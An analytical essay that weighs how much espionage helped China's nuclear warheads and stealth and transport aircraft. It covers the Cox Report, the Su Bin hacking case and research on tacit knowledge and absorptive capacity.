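In 1995 a "walk-in", or uninvited volunteer, approached the CIA outside China and handed over an official Chinese document classified "Secret". According to the declassified Cox Report, the document contained design information on the W88 warhead and technical information on five other American warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in.

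Nobody has publicly explained why China would reveal its own espionage. It may have wanted the United States to take the Chinese nuclear force more seriously, or to suspect American scientists. The American analysts who examined the document concluded that it contained real secrets, even though it was planted. The sender's motives give more reason to doubt that the document fairly represented the Chinese programme as a whole than to doubt that the secrets were real.

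The document is weaker evidence that China had used the secrets. Its writers treated American warheads as the standard against which China should measure its own, which engineers could do without blueprints. *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, by Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, lists what the intelligence agencies thought China had obtained. The list includes design information on only two warheads, the W70 (obtained in the late 1970s) and the W88 (obtained between 1984 and 1988). It also includes classified facts about four others, such as the ratio of weight to yield. The W88 has several thousand parts, and Spratt reported that most people who knew the weapon found it hard to believe China had a full set of drawings.

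### Copied or informed?

The committee's original task was to investigate American help with Chinese satellite launches. Its staff learned of the W88 loss only in mid-October 1998, and the committee held two hearings on it before completing its classified report in January 1999. Spratt called the record on warheads much thinner than the one on satellites. The committee relied heavily on one witness, Notra Trulock of the Energy Department's intelligence office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*.

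The committee itself recommended that the government assess the damage more fully. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), the agency's director gave the job to Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programmes. His team included weapon designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories. The CIA published their unclassified findings in April 1999, a month before the Cox Report became public.

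| Question | Cox Committee | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads | At least basic design information on several, including the W88; blueprints unknown |
| How would it use it? | New warheads would "exploit elements" of American designs | More likely to "inform their own program" than to copy |
| How much time did it save? | "Years of effort and resources" | Espionage "probably accelerated" the programme; no figure |
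| What had changed by 1999? | No immediate change in the strategic balance | No apparent modernisation of deployed forces |

The two accounts are closer on copying than the public argument suggested. The committee conceded that China "might not reproduce exact replicas" and would face considerable technical challenges if it tried to deploy one. The agencies thought the stolen information had helped China concentrate on productive lines of research and avoid less promising ones. Soviet bomb designers had gained a similar advantage from spies in the 1940s.

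They differ over whether anyone could measure the gain. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, Chinese designers had also learned from conferences, publications, declassified American documents, press leaks and their own research, and the team could not determine how much each had contributed. A senior intelligence official told reporters that experts did not know whether China had acquired documents or had heard secrets that American scientists let slip at meetings (Los Angeles Times (1999)). The committee also wrote that estimating the acceleration was complicated "because so much is unknown", but it still estimated that China had saved years.

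The committee's best argument for a large saving was the number of tests. China had conducted only 45, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France, and the committee thought 45 were too few to develop advanced warheads without help. Garwin points out that Britain also conducted 45, but this is a weak rejoinder because Britain had a great deal of official American help. The committee's comparison is also weak, because many American tests served to develop dozens of different weapons or to study the effects of explosions. The American total is therefore weak evidence of how many tests one compact warhead needs.

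Admiral David Jeremiah led an outside panel that reviewed the agencies' assessment and agreed with it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*, the panel saw "major gaps" in the Chinese programme. It also thought that American research had usually kept the United States ahead of rivals who used its secrets, and that cuts to research had made thefts more damaging. The panel's agreement makes a careless error less likely, but it isn't a second estimate, because the panel only reviewed the agencies' work.

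A third official body, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), reported in June on security at the laboratories. Its panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, found that the Energy Department had resisted security reforms for decades and proposed moving the nuclear weapons work into a more independent agency. But the panel also thought the alarm was exaggerated, writing, "Possible damage has been minted as probable disaster" (quoted in FAS's *China Spy Report Is Melodrama*, 1999). Neither this criticism nor the evidence of poor security settled what China had copied, since a laboratory can have poor security for years without losing a particular design.

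### The Stanford critique and the committee's reply

Michael May, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, edited the Stanford critique. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote its chapter on warheads. He objected that the committee had traced no existing Chinese weapon to an American source, and had not shown how far the stolen information went beyond published reference books. China had tested a device that may have used principles similar to those of the W88, but it was believed to be larger and, in Panofsky's view, was not even remotely a copy. Spratt, who also criticized the report, nevertheless called the device a "W-88 derivative". The two men may have meant the same thing, since a device can use a borrowed idea without resembling the original.

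Panofsky and Garwin also doubted that China would want a W88. Its narrow cone improves accuracy, which matters to a country that plans to hit missile silos, but China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and needed them only to threaten cities in retaliation. To fit a warhead into the cone, Chinese designers would have had to make the warhead narrower or add heavy ballast to the nose. Garwin judged that China would not reproduce the weapon even if it had every detail.

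The critique also found factual mistakes. The committee wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, when it had deployed three types. Three computer codes that the committee listed as Chinese acquisitions were reactor-engineering programs available worldwide. These errors don't disprove the W88 theft, but they suggest nobody with technical knowledge checked the text carefully.

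The critique contains a factual error, and some of its arguments go too far. Johnston and colleagues wrongly dated the intelligence agencies' findings to 1998 and credited them to Jeremiah's panel. Panofsky correctly wrote that the agencies had not confirmed that espionage saved China years, but they had said that it probably accelerated the programme. He also argued repeatedly that China could not field a new warhead without testing it. That is a good response to fears about future designs, but a poor one to the claim that W88 data stolen by 1988 had helped with the warheads China tested from 1992 to 1996. Panofsky, Garwin and Spratt all supported the test ban treaty, so they had a reason to stress how little stolen designs were worth without tests.

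The committee's defenders mostly relied on evidence the public could not see. In *An Accurate Reading of the Cox Committee Report*, Bereuter (1999) told the House that either the public or the classified version supported every finding. Bereuter, a Republican on the committee, was answering an attack by the physicist James Gordon Prather, who had denied there was any evidence of Chinese espionage at the laboratories. OC Weekly, a local newspaper hostile to Cox, reported that a Republican staff member responded to the Stanford critique by saying it contained its authors' opinions, which "might be right or wrong".

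A public report can fairly leave out classified evidence, but that is a weak defense of the committee here, because Walpole's team had access to the most sensitive intelligence and still declined to say how much China had gained. Bereuter's good answer to Prather's denial was that Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had pleaded guilty to passing classified information to Chinese scientists in 1985. Lee's plea shows that espionage took place, but the information concerned the use of lasers to create tiny fusion explosions, so the plea doesn't show that China obtained a warhead design from him.

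### Wen Ho Lee and the simulation codes

To find the source of the W88 leak, Energy Department investigators compared a list of people who had worked on the warhead with a list of those who had travelled to China or met Chinese scientists. By spring 1995 they had a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos who is unrelated to Peter Lee. This method could work only if the leak came from the people they were checking, but W88 information had also gone to other laboratories, the Defense Department and its contractors.

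Investigators later found that Wen Ho Lee had copied weapon simulation codes from a classified computer system to an unclassified one and onto portable tapes. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. Some counts alleged that he intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, but none accused him of giving the codes to anyone. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to time served and apologised for how the government had held him.

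The case established that Lee had copied the codes without permission, but not that China received them or who had leaked the W88 information. The Cox Report does not name Lee and bases its W88 claims on the walk-in document, so the collapse of the case against him is not evidence against those claims.

If China did get the codes, their value would have depended on what Chinese designers already knew. Separate codes simulate different parts of a hydrogen bomb's explosion, from the implosion of its first stage, an atomic bomb, to the ignition of the fuel in its second. The physics is too complicated to calculate exactly, so American designers adjusted the codes to match the results of real explosions.

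In a hypothetical example, a program overstates the yield of one kind of device. In three tests the yield was 80 percent of the calculated figure, so the designers multiply the program's answer by 0.8. A foreign designer with the code can see the 0.8 but may not know which devices it came from or why the calculation was too high. If she changes the shape of the device, the right factor may still be 0.8 or may be 0.3. She could find out by testing the new device. Someone who had worked on the original tests might at least warn her that the factor no longer applied.

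Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos when the W88's basic test took place, wrote in 1999, "No nation would ever stockpile any device based on another nation's computer codes." Garwin agreed that even American designers would have little confidence in a modern first stage they had not tested at full yield. Panofsky thought the codes would give China some useful background but not a new weapon.

Spratt took the loss more seriously. He called the codes a "mother-lode of empirical data", because the adjustments preserve some of what the United States learned from more than a thousand tests. China was also better placed to use them than most countries because it had experienced designers and its own test results. It could simulate warheads it had already tested and see where the American codes' predictions failed. The codes would have been more useful for understanding and maintaining those warheads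 than for designing very different ones, since China could no longer check a new design with a test explosion after July 1996.

### What China deployed

The forecasts of 1999 can now be compared with the missiles China went on to field:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The DF-31 could fly in 1999 and enter service as soon as 2002 | Cox Committee | It flew in August 1999 and entered service around 2006 |
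| China could put several warheads on each new mobile missile within a few years of deciding to | Cox Committee | The DF-31 appears to carry one; the larger DF-41, built to carry several, appeared on parade in 2019 |
| The 20 or so missiles able to reach the United States were unlikely to more than double in a decade | Panofsky | Roughly right for the decade, but China had hundreds by the mid-2020s |

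The committee correctly predicted that China would deploy mobile missiles with smaller warheads, but China would probably have done so without stealing anything. It had begun these missile programmes to protect its force from a first strike, and it had tested small warheads before the committee existed. The warhead designs are still secret, so the deployed missiles do not reveal how much American information China used.

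The dates suggest that the warhead did not hold up deployment. China finished nuclear testing in 1996, and the DF-31 entered service about ten years later. Even if the theft saved three years of warhead design, China would have had the warhead in 1999 without it, still well before the missile was ready.

The test ban complicates this calculation, because without the stolen information China might have reached 1996 with its small warhead unproven, and then had to choose between more tests and signing the treaty. Saving a few years before such a deadline could matter far more than saving them at another time. But China probably had an alternative in the warhead already carried by its shorter-range DF-21. By the estimates in the Stanford critique, that warhead had a yield of 200 to 300 kilotons and fit within a payload of 600 kilograms, less than the DF-31 could lift. Engineers would have had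 to protect it from the greater heat of an intercontinental flight. Nobody outside China knows whether its design drew on the W70 theft of the late 1970s.

In 2015 the Pentagon reported that China had put multiple warheads on some of its missiles, all of them DF-5s, an old silo-based type. US intelligence agencies had said in 1999 that China had been technically able to do this for many years. The delay was therefore probably due more to Chinese policy than to the lack of any American secret.

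## Chinese cyber theft of military aircraft designs

China keeps its warhead designs secret, but anyone can photograph its aircraft, and American court records describe some of the files that hackers stole while Chinese engineers were developing those aircraft. In 2016 a businessman named Su Bin pleaded guilty in California to helping Chinese military officers steal data on the C-17 transport and on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. China has since put into service a transport and two stealth fighters that resemble these American aircraft to varying degrees. The court records show what the thieves took and how valuable they thought it was, and the aircraft show what Chinese industry can build, but neither shows whether Chinese engineers used the stolen data.

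### How Su and the hackers worked

Su ran Lode-Tech, a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he began conspiring with two men in China in October 2008. In December 2009 he emailed one of them the names and positions of American executives under the heading "Target". The hackers tricked people into clicking links that installed malware, according to The Washington Times (2019), and by January 2010 they were inside Boeing's network. CNN (2019) reports that they had access for three years before anyone discovered it.

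Su's most important job was choosing what to steal. One list of C-17 files ran to 1,467 pages and, according to Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014), covered 50,000 files. Su highlighted 146 files and folders. He also translated stolen documents and showed some C-17 files to experts in China. The group used couriers to carry the material into China, usually from Hong Kong or Macau, to avoid diplomatic and legal trouble.

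Jeffrey Carr (2014), in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, read the original complaint as describing hackers for hire. Prosecutors later identified the two hackers as Chinese military officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*, the group addressed its reports to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff, which handled military intelligence. The operation was therefore state espionage, even though Su hoped to sell the data. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison, and Su's lawyers asked for 30. In July 2016 the judge sentenced him to 46 months and fined him $10,000.

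### What they took

The C-17 theft was by far the largest. The group claimed to have 630,000 files on the aircraft, totalling 65 gigabytes. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) cites one hacker's claim that they had stolen 85,000. The two figures may cover different batches, and both come from the thieves, who had reason to exaggerate. The files included drawings and flight test documents, according to Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016).

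Investigators believed the group had about 220 megabytes of data on the F-22, according to The Register (2016), less than 1 percent of the claimed C-17 haul. The best-documented item is a presentation on the launcher that pushes missiles out of the fighter's internal weapons bay. An engineer had written it by 2004 to train maintenance staff, and it was more than 140 pages long. One of the hackers emailed Su photographs of it on a computer screen in April 2010. The engineer told the court that a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. That is believable, but the presentation would not help anyone design the rest of the aircraft.

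Su translated a flight test plan for the F-35 and emailed it to one of the hackers in May 2012. Lockheed Martin had spent 59,959 hours preparing the original, about 30 years of work for one person. It set out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many hours to fly them and how to test each component. The plan would have shown people who had never tested a stealth fighter how an experienced company organised the job. A Chinese team could not have followed it as written, because their aircraft was different and the original dated from 2001, when Lockheed was still designing the F-35.

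### What the thieves said it was worth

Su wrote that F-35 test plans and blueprints would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels" and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". In November 2011 he edited a report on stolen documents about another military programme, which the court papers call Project A. It said the documents had "extremely vital significance in our country's speeding up the development" of the project. This is the closest the case comes to direct evidence that theft sped up development. But the same report asked for support to acquire more documents, so its writers had a reason to exaggerate, as Soviet ministries had when they reported their savings.

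Su expected "big money" for the C-17 data and complained that a Chinese company was "too stingy" for paying $5,000. The low price suggests that the company was not desperate for the files, but it doesn't prove that they were useless. Very few Chinese companies could build a large transport aircraft, so Su had little bargaining power, and the buyer may have expected to get the same files free from military intelligence.

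American prosecutors put a value on only seven C-17 manuals, which they estimated were worth between $1.5 million and $1.9 million. They estimated how many hours Boeing needed to produce each page and priced the engineering work at $200 an hour. The defence's expert, who had not examined the manuals, put their value at about $742,000. The dispute mattered because a loss of more than $1.5 million called for a longer sentence, but neither estimate measures what China gained.

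Kidwell, the historian of the US Air Force investigative agency that worked on the case, goes further in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. She writes that the stolen files allowed China to reverse-engineer many aircraft components and save much time and money, but acknowledges that much of the material was not classified, sensitive or export-controlled. She does not identify any Chinese component copied from the files, so her account adds little to the evidence that China used them.

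### The F-35 intrusions and the 2013 list

Other hackers besides Su's group also targeted the F-35. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. The officials said that the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection. Security Affairs' *Chinese hacker sentenced* lists stolen heating maps, designs for cooling exhaust gases and the aircraft's method of tracking targets. These details appear to come from a leaked presentation by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. If so, they are evidence of what the agency believed China had, but not of what Su's group took.

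In May 2013 The Washington Post published a list of more than two dozen weapon systems whose designs hackers had compromised. The list came from a confidential report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and included the F-35, the Patriot missile defence system and the Black Hawk helicopter. Officials told the newspaper that Chinese hackers were responsible for most of the breaches, although the board did not accuse China. The list gave neither the dates nor the extent of the intrusions, so a compromised design could mean anything from a few documents at a subcontractor to most of the drawings.

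The leaks may be continuing. Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China's rival J-35*, argues that supply-chain failures and decades of Chinese espionage have exposed the F-35 to serious security risks. But this exposure is not evidence that a stolen design reached a Chinese factory. A recent leak also could not have helped design an aircraft that was already flying when the leak occurred.

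### The aircraft and their supposed models

| Chinese aircraft | Supposed model | Model: first flight, in service | Chinese aircraft: first flight, in service | Years later in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 fighter | F-22 | 1997, 2005 | 2011, 2017 | 12 |
| J-35A fighter | F-35 | 2006, 2015 | 2012 (as the FC-31), 2025 | 10 |
| Y-20 transport | C-17 | 1991, 1995 | 2013, 2016 | 21 |

The Y-20 is the best candidate for a stolen design, because the theft was large and its date is known. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out* (2016) reports that people have credited Su's data with enabling the manufacturer to develop the plane. Business Insider notes similarities from nose to tail, but also that the Y-20 is lighter and carries less. It adds that Beijing has denied stealing American technology for its weapons.

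China approved the Y-20 around 2006 or 2007, and the hackers didn't enter Boeing's network until 2010, so the stolen files could not have influenced the decision to build such an aircraft, or probably its basic layout. They could have helped with detailed design, testing or manuals during the three years before the first flight. The Y-20 took about ten years from approval to service, roughly as long as the C-17 took after its full-scale development contract in 1985. The files therefore saved no obvious time, although China might have needed longer without them. China also had to use Russian engines at first.

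The J-20 looks less like the F-22, its supposed model. It is longer and has small extra wings, called canards, behind the cockpit. Unlike the F-22, it also has an infrared sensor under the nose, similar to one on the F-35. The J-35A looks much more like an F-35, but has two engines instead of one. Both Chinese fighters need smooth, angled surfaces to deflect radar waves, so similar shapes are weak evidence of copying, as with Soviet aircraft. Stealth also depends on radar-absorbing materials and on how precisely workers fit the panels together. Photographs cannot show how well either fighter does on these, or how well its software combines sensor data.

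Su received the photographs of the F-22's launcher nine months before the J-20's first flight, far too late for them to shape the aircraft. Other hackers may have taken more useful data earlier. The J-35A entered service about 13 years after its first flight as the FC-31, while the F-35 took less than 9. But the FC-31 had no confirmed military customer for years, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the copying was.

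### Why complexity might defeat a thief

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argued that weapons had become so difficult to imitate that copying them no longer saved time or money. It challenged the idea that latecomers have an advantage because others have already paid for the research. Former officials had warned that cyberespionage could cause the United States to lose its technological lead.

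Their explanation is that modern weapons have many more parts, and that each part must work more precisely and with more of the others. A weapon with 10 subsystems has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, while one with 100 has 4,950. More parts also make a defect more likely. If each part independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious defect, an assembly of 1,000 parts will be free of defects about 90 percent of the time, but one of 20,000 parts only about 14 percent of the time. Engineers find and fix faults by testing, but that takes time and experience that an imitator hoped to do without.

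The researchers compared China's efforts to match American stealth fighters with Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain completed in 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship about three years later, and its companies could use much of their existing skill in steel, engines and guns. China was still struggling after decades of work, although it had far better access to foreign information than Germany had. Much of the knowledge it lacked was also tacit. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quoted the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

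Two cases cannot establish a general trend, and these two differ in more than the complexity of the weapons. Germany was already a leading industrial power in 1906, while China was poor when it began work on stealth fighters in the 1990s. A poor country might have needed decades even to build simpler weapons.

The article drew several replies, including Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley accepted the argument for the most advanced systems but pointed out that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. His objection limits the argument more than it refutes it. A country could also win a war with many weapons slightly worse than its rival's.

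Gilli and Gilli argued in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a fighter leaves little room for error. They wrote that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. They said that China lagged in engines, aerospace software and stealth, and pointed to serious problems with the J-15, an older type of fighter. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, was less confident that the American lead would last. It noted that the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology but that China's technological capabilities were growing as fast as its economy.

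### Engines and factories since 2019

Jet engines are a good test of the argument because they require difficult materials and extreme precision, and China was clearly behind in making them. The J-20 first used Russian engines. It switched to the Chinese WS-10C in 2020, and videos from December 2025 showed the first J-20s in service with the much more advanced WS-15, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc sở hữu tiêm kích tàng hình J-20*. The F-22 entered service with its own advanced engine 20 years earlier.

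China had meanwhile tried to get American engines by other means. In 2016 a federal court sentenced Wenxia Man of San Diego to 50 months in prison for conspiring to export fighter engines and related technical data to China (U.S. Department of Justice's *California Woman Sentenced to 50 Months in Prison*). Her conviction does not show that any engine reached China. Even if China obtained useful engine data from other thefts, it spent decades developing the WS-15, which supports Gilli and Gilli's view that such technology is hard to copy.

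Engines held back the J-20's performance but did not determine when it entered service, because China could buy Russian ones in the meantime. This makes it more plausible that stolen information brought the service date forward by helping with the airframe, electronics or testing.

Production has grown much faster than the 2019 argument suggested. J. Michael Dahm, an analyst who studied satellite images of Chinese aircraft factories, estimated that the Chengdu plant could be building up to 100 J-20s a year, according to FlightGlobal's *China surges production capacity for J-20 and J-35 stealth fighters* (2026). The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, put the 2025 figure at 120. Lockheed builds about 156 F-35s a year for the United States and its allies. Dahm also identified a new factory of over 370,000 square metres in Shenyang, probably for the J-35 and J-35A,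 and expected China to be able to build 300 to 400 fighters of all types a year from 2027.

Estimates of the fleet's size vary more. Osborn's *1,000 Jets by 2030?* cites a RUSI count of around 300 J-20s in service by mid-2025. Kiến Thức puts the total at more than 500 and perhaps over 600, partly by assuming that each of 18 brigades has its full 28 aircraft. Adding 120 a year to RUSI's count gives only about 420 by mid-2026, so the higher figures probably include aircraft that some brigades have not yet received. Even 420 would be more than twice the number of F-22s the United States put into service.

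China is also improving these aircraft. El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026) reports that the J-35A is getting more powerful engines and better sensors after about a year in service. A country that could only copy the F-35 would have to wait for its next version before making such upgrades.

None of this shows that a J-20 is as good as an F-22 or F-35. Lockheed's chief executive says the F-35 is better, but his company sells it, and the data needed to compare the aircraft are secret. Gilli and Gilli were probably right that theft could not replace a strong industrial base. But China went on to build such a base, which makes their expectation that American superiority would not soon erode look much weaker.

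### Theft, purchases and investment

James Lewis, an American technology analyst, gave the most convincing explanation for China's progress. In 2014 testimony published as USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, he attributed better Chinese weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some bought and some stolen. He thought Chinese applied research was still too weak to produce most modern weapons by itself.

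China bought Russian Su-27 fighters in the 1990s and built more under licence, which gave its factories years of practice on a modern aircraft before the J-20 flew. Chinese companies developed the J-16 from the Su-27 family and still build it in large numbers. A study that compared China before and after the cyber thefts would therefore attribute to hacking some of what engineers had learned from Russian suppliers.

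Domestic investment explains the recent growth in production better than theft does. Since 2021 the Chengdu plant alone has added 278,700 square metres of manufacturing space, and China had to pay for the buildings, machines and workers. Stolen test plans and component designs may have helped engineers avoid mistakes, and the aircraft might have arrived later or performed worse without them. But nobody has published a credible estimate of when China would have fielded the J-20, J-35A or Y-20 without espionage. The evidence is consistent with theft having saved several years on one of them, or almost no time.

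The newest Chinese designs are harder still to explain as copies. The J-36, a large aircraft with three engines and no tail, and the smaller J-50 have been seen flying. Indian Defense News' *China Ramps Up Stealth Fighter Production With J-20, J-35 Jets* (2026) treats them as the next generation of fighters. No known American fighter has the J-36's layout. Its designers may have used stolen research on materials or electronics, but they had no finished American aircraft to copy.

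## Case studies of tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

Gilli and Gilli attributed China's slow progress with stealth aircraft partly to tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. Weapons programmes are a poor test of that explanation because many other things can delay them. Some of the best evidence on tacit knowledge comes from a laser that cost no more than about £2,000 to build.

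### Polanyi and the TEA laser

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall. Polanyi worked out the rule that riders follow without knowing it, which is that for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed. A rider going half as fast must turn four times as sharply, but learning this rule would not keep a beginner upright.

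If technical work depends on tacit knowledge, a thief could take every document in a laboratory and still be unable to do what its staff do. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which most of the documents were freely available. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory built a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, although other physicists had told its inventors this was impossible. Electricity usually crosses gas at that pressure as a single arc, so the Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the tube instead of along it. They kept the device, known as the TEA laser, secret for two years. Most British physicists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and a journal article followed in June.

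Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the TEA laser reached seven British laboratories, two run by the government and five in universities. The laboratories could work from published articles, and unpublished reports were also circulating. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who went to work there. On two occasions, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed.

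Scientists often learned small physical details through contact with other laboratories. The laser has a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, connected to its top electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench, which would make the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode.

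Even the successful laboratories did not always know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

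Some of the knowledge missing in the study could have been written down, since anyone who knows that the lead must be short can say so in a sentence. Some physicists also withheld details on purpose, and a spy might have found those in their notebooks. Collins (2001) distinguished several kinds of unspoken knowledge, including what scientists conceal, what they don't realise others need to be told, and what they don't know they are using. Stolen files may contain the first two but are unlikely to contain the third.

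Lack of contact also did not delay every laboratory for long. The leading British laboratory and a French one built the second, more sophisticated version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians.

### Cohen and Levinthal's model

Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on what its staff already knew. Economists have modeled this effect. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) assumed that companies do research partly to learn from other people's research. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argued that a company's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside knowledge, depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects.

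The model's main equation is:

zᵢ = Mᵢ + γᵢ(θ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mⱼ + T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zᵢ | New technical knowledge that company i gains |
| Mᵢ | Company i's own research |
| γᵢ | Its absorptive capacity, from 0 to 1, which rises with Mᵢ |
| θ | Share of rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 to 1 |
| Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mⱼ | Total research by all its rivals |
| T | Knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research |

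Espionage raises θ. Suppose that rivals do 100 units of research, that T is 20, and that spies raise θ from 0.5 to 1. The outside knowledge within reach then grows from 70 units to 120. Suppose also that γ = M / (M + 18), a formula chosen only for illustration. The same theft is then worth very different amounts to different recipients:

| Own research | Absorptive capacity | Knowledge gained without theft | Knowledge gained with theft | Value of the theft |
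|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 53 | 78 | 25 |

Absorptive capacity also depends on how hard the material is to learn. If the 18 in the formula is raised to 162 for a harder subject, the recipient with 18 units of research has an absorptive capacity of 0.1, and the theft is worth 5 units to it instead of 25.

Theft can leave a recipient worse off. If a recipient with 18 units of research cuts back to 2 because it expects to rely on stolen designs, it gains 14 units of knowledge a year, compared with 53 before the theft. Engineers lose their skills gradually, so in practice the loss would build up over time. Macrakis saw a similar harm in East Germany.

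The statistical tests in the 1989 article support the prediction that ease of learning affects how much companies spend on research, but they don't measure what any company learned, let alone what a state learned from stolen files. The finding that stolen information helped most in East German industries near the technological frontier is more direct evidence, though diminishing returns could also explain it.

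### What bomb designers know

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even if it had all the documents. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) reprints the article almost unchanged.

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they said even the best left out important physics. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working alongside experienced designers. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. Judgement also mattered in manufacturing. For each type of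 weapon, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California received 150 to 200 reports a month of nicked or scratched parts and had to decide which parts were safe to use.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these witnesses had an interest in the answer, because a ban on nuclear tests threatened their work and tests seem more necessary if designers rely on judgement. In *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, Spinardi (1998) adds that disagreements about how much tacit knowledge matters tend to follow people's interests.

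The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had badly underestimated the engineering needed to turn an idea into a weapon. But they were building the first atomic bomb, so their experience does not show how much of that engineering a thief would have to repeat.

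In an experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They had excellent training and never had to manufacture anything, but the result is good evidence that a basic design does not require an apprenticeship with experienced designers.

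### Britain after Los Alamos

Britain should have had an advantage over other countries trying to copy the American bomb, because more than twenty scientists from its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, some of them on central problems. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British left their written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying for the Soviet Union had kept the details fresh in his mind. The British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one on 3 October 1952.

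According to MacKenzie, the scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but knew much less about how to make them. None of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. A 1944 plan had provided for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

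The British eventually departed from the original design. They wanted to finish assembling the bomb in flight, for safety, but worried that this might accidentally set off a chain reaction, so they changed the core in 1950. In 1951 they changed the design again to compress the core more strongly. Some of the extra work therefore came from British requirements and would not have been needed for an exact copy.

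Britain's case is evidence that rebuilding a known weapon takes a lot of work, but weaker evidence that missing know-how delayed the test. Britain also had to build its own reactors. The first started up in October 1950, and usable plutonium arrived only in 1952. Other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. Knowing more about the bomb itself would have brought the test forward very little unless the plutonium had also come sooner.

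The theory does not easily explain why the Soviet Union developed a bomb faster than Britain. Soviet designers had documents but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, and they tested a bomb four years after their all-out effort began. Britain had experienced people and took nearly six years. Experience may still have helped, but the Soviet programme was far larger, which suggests that money and labour can make up for a lack of it.

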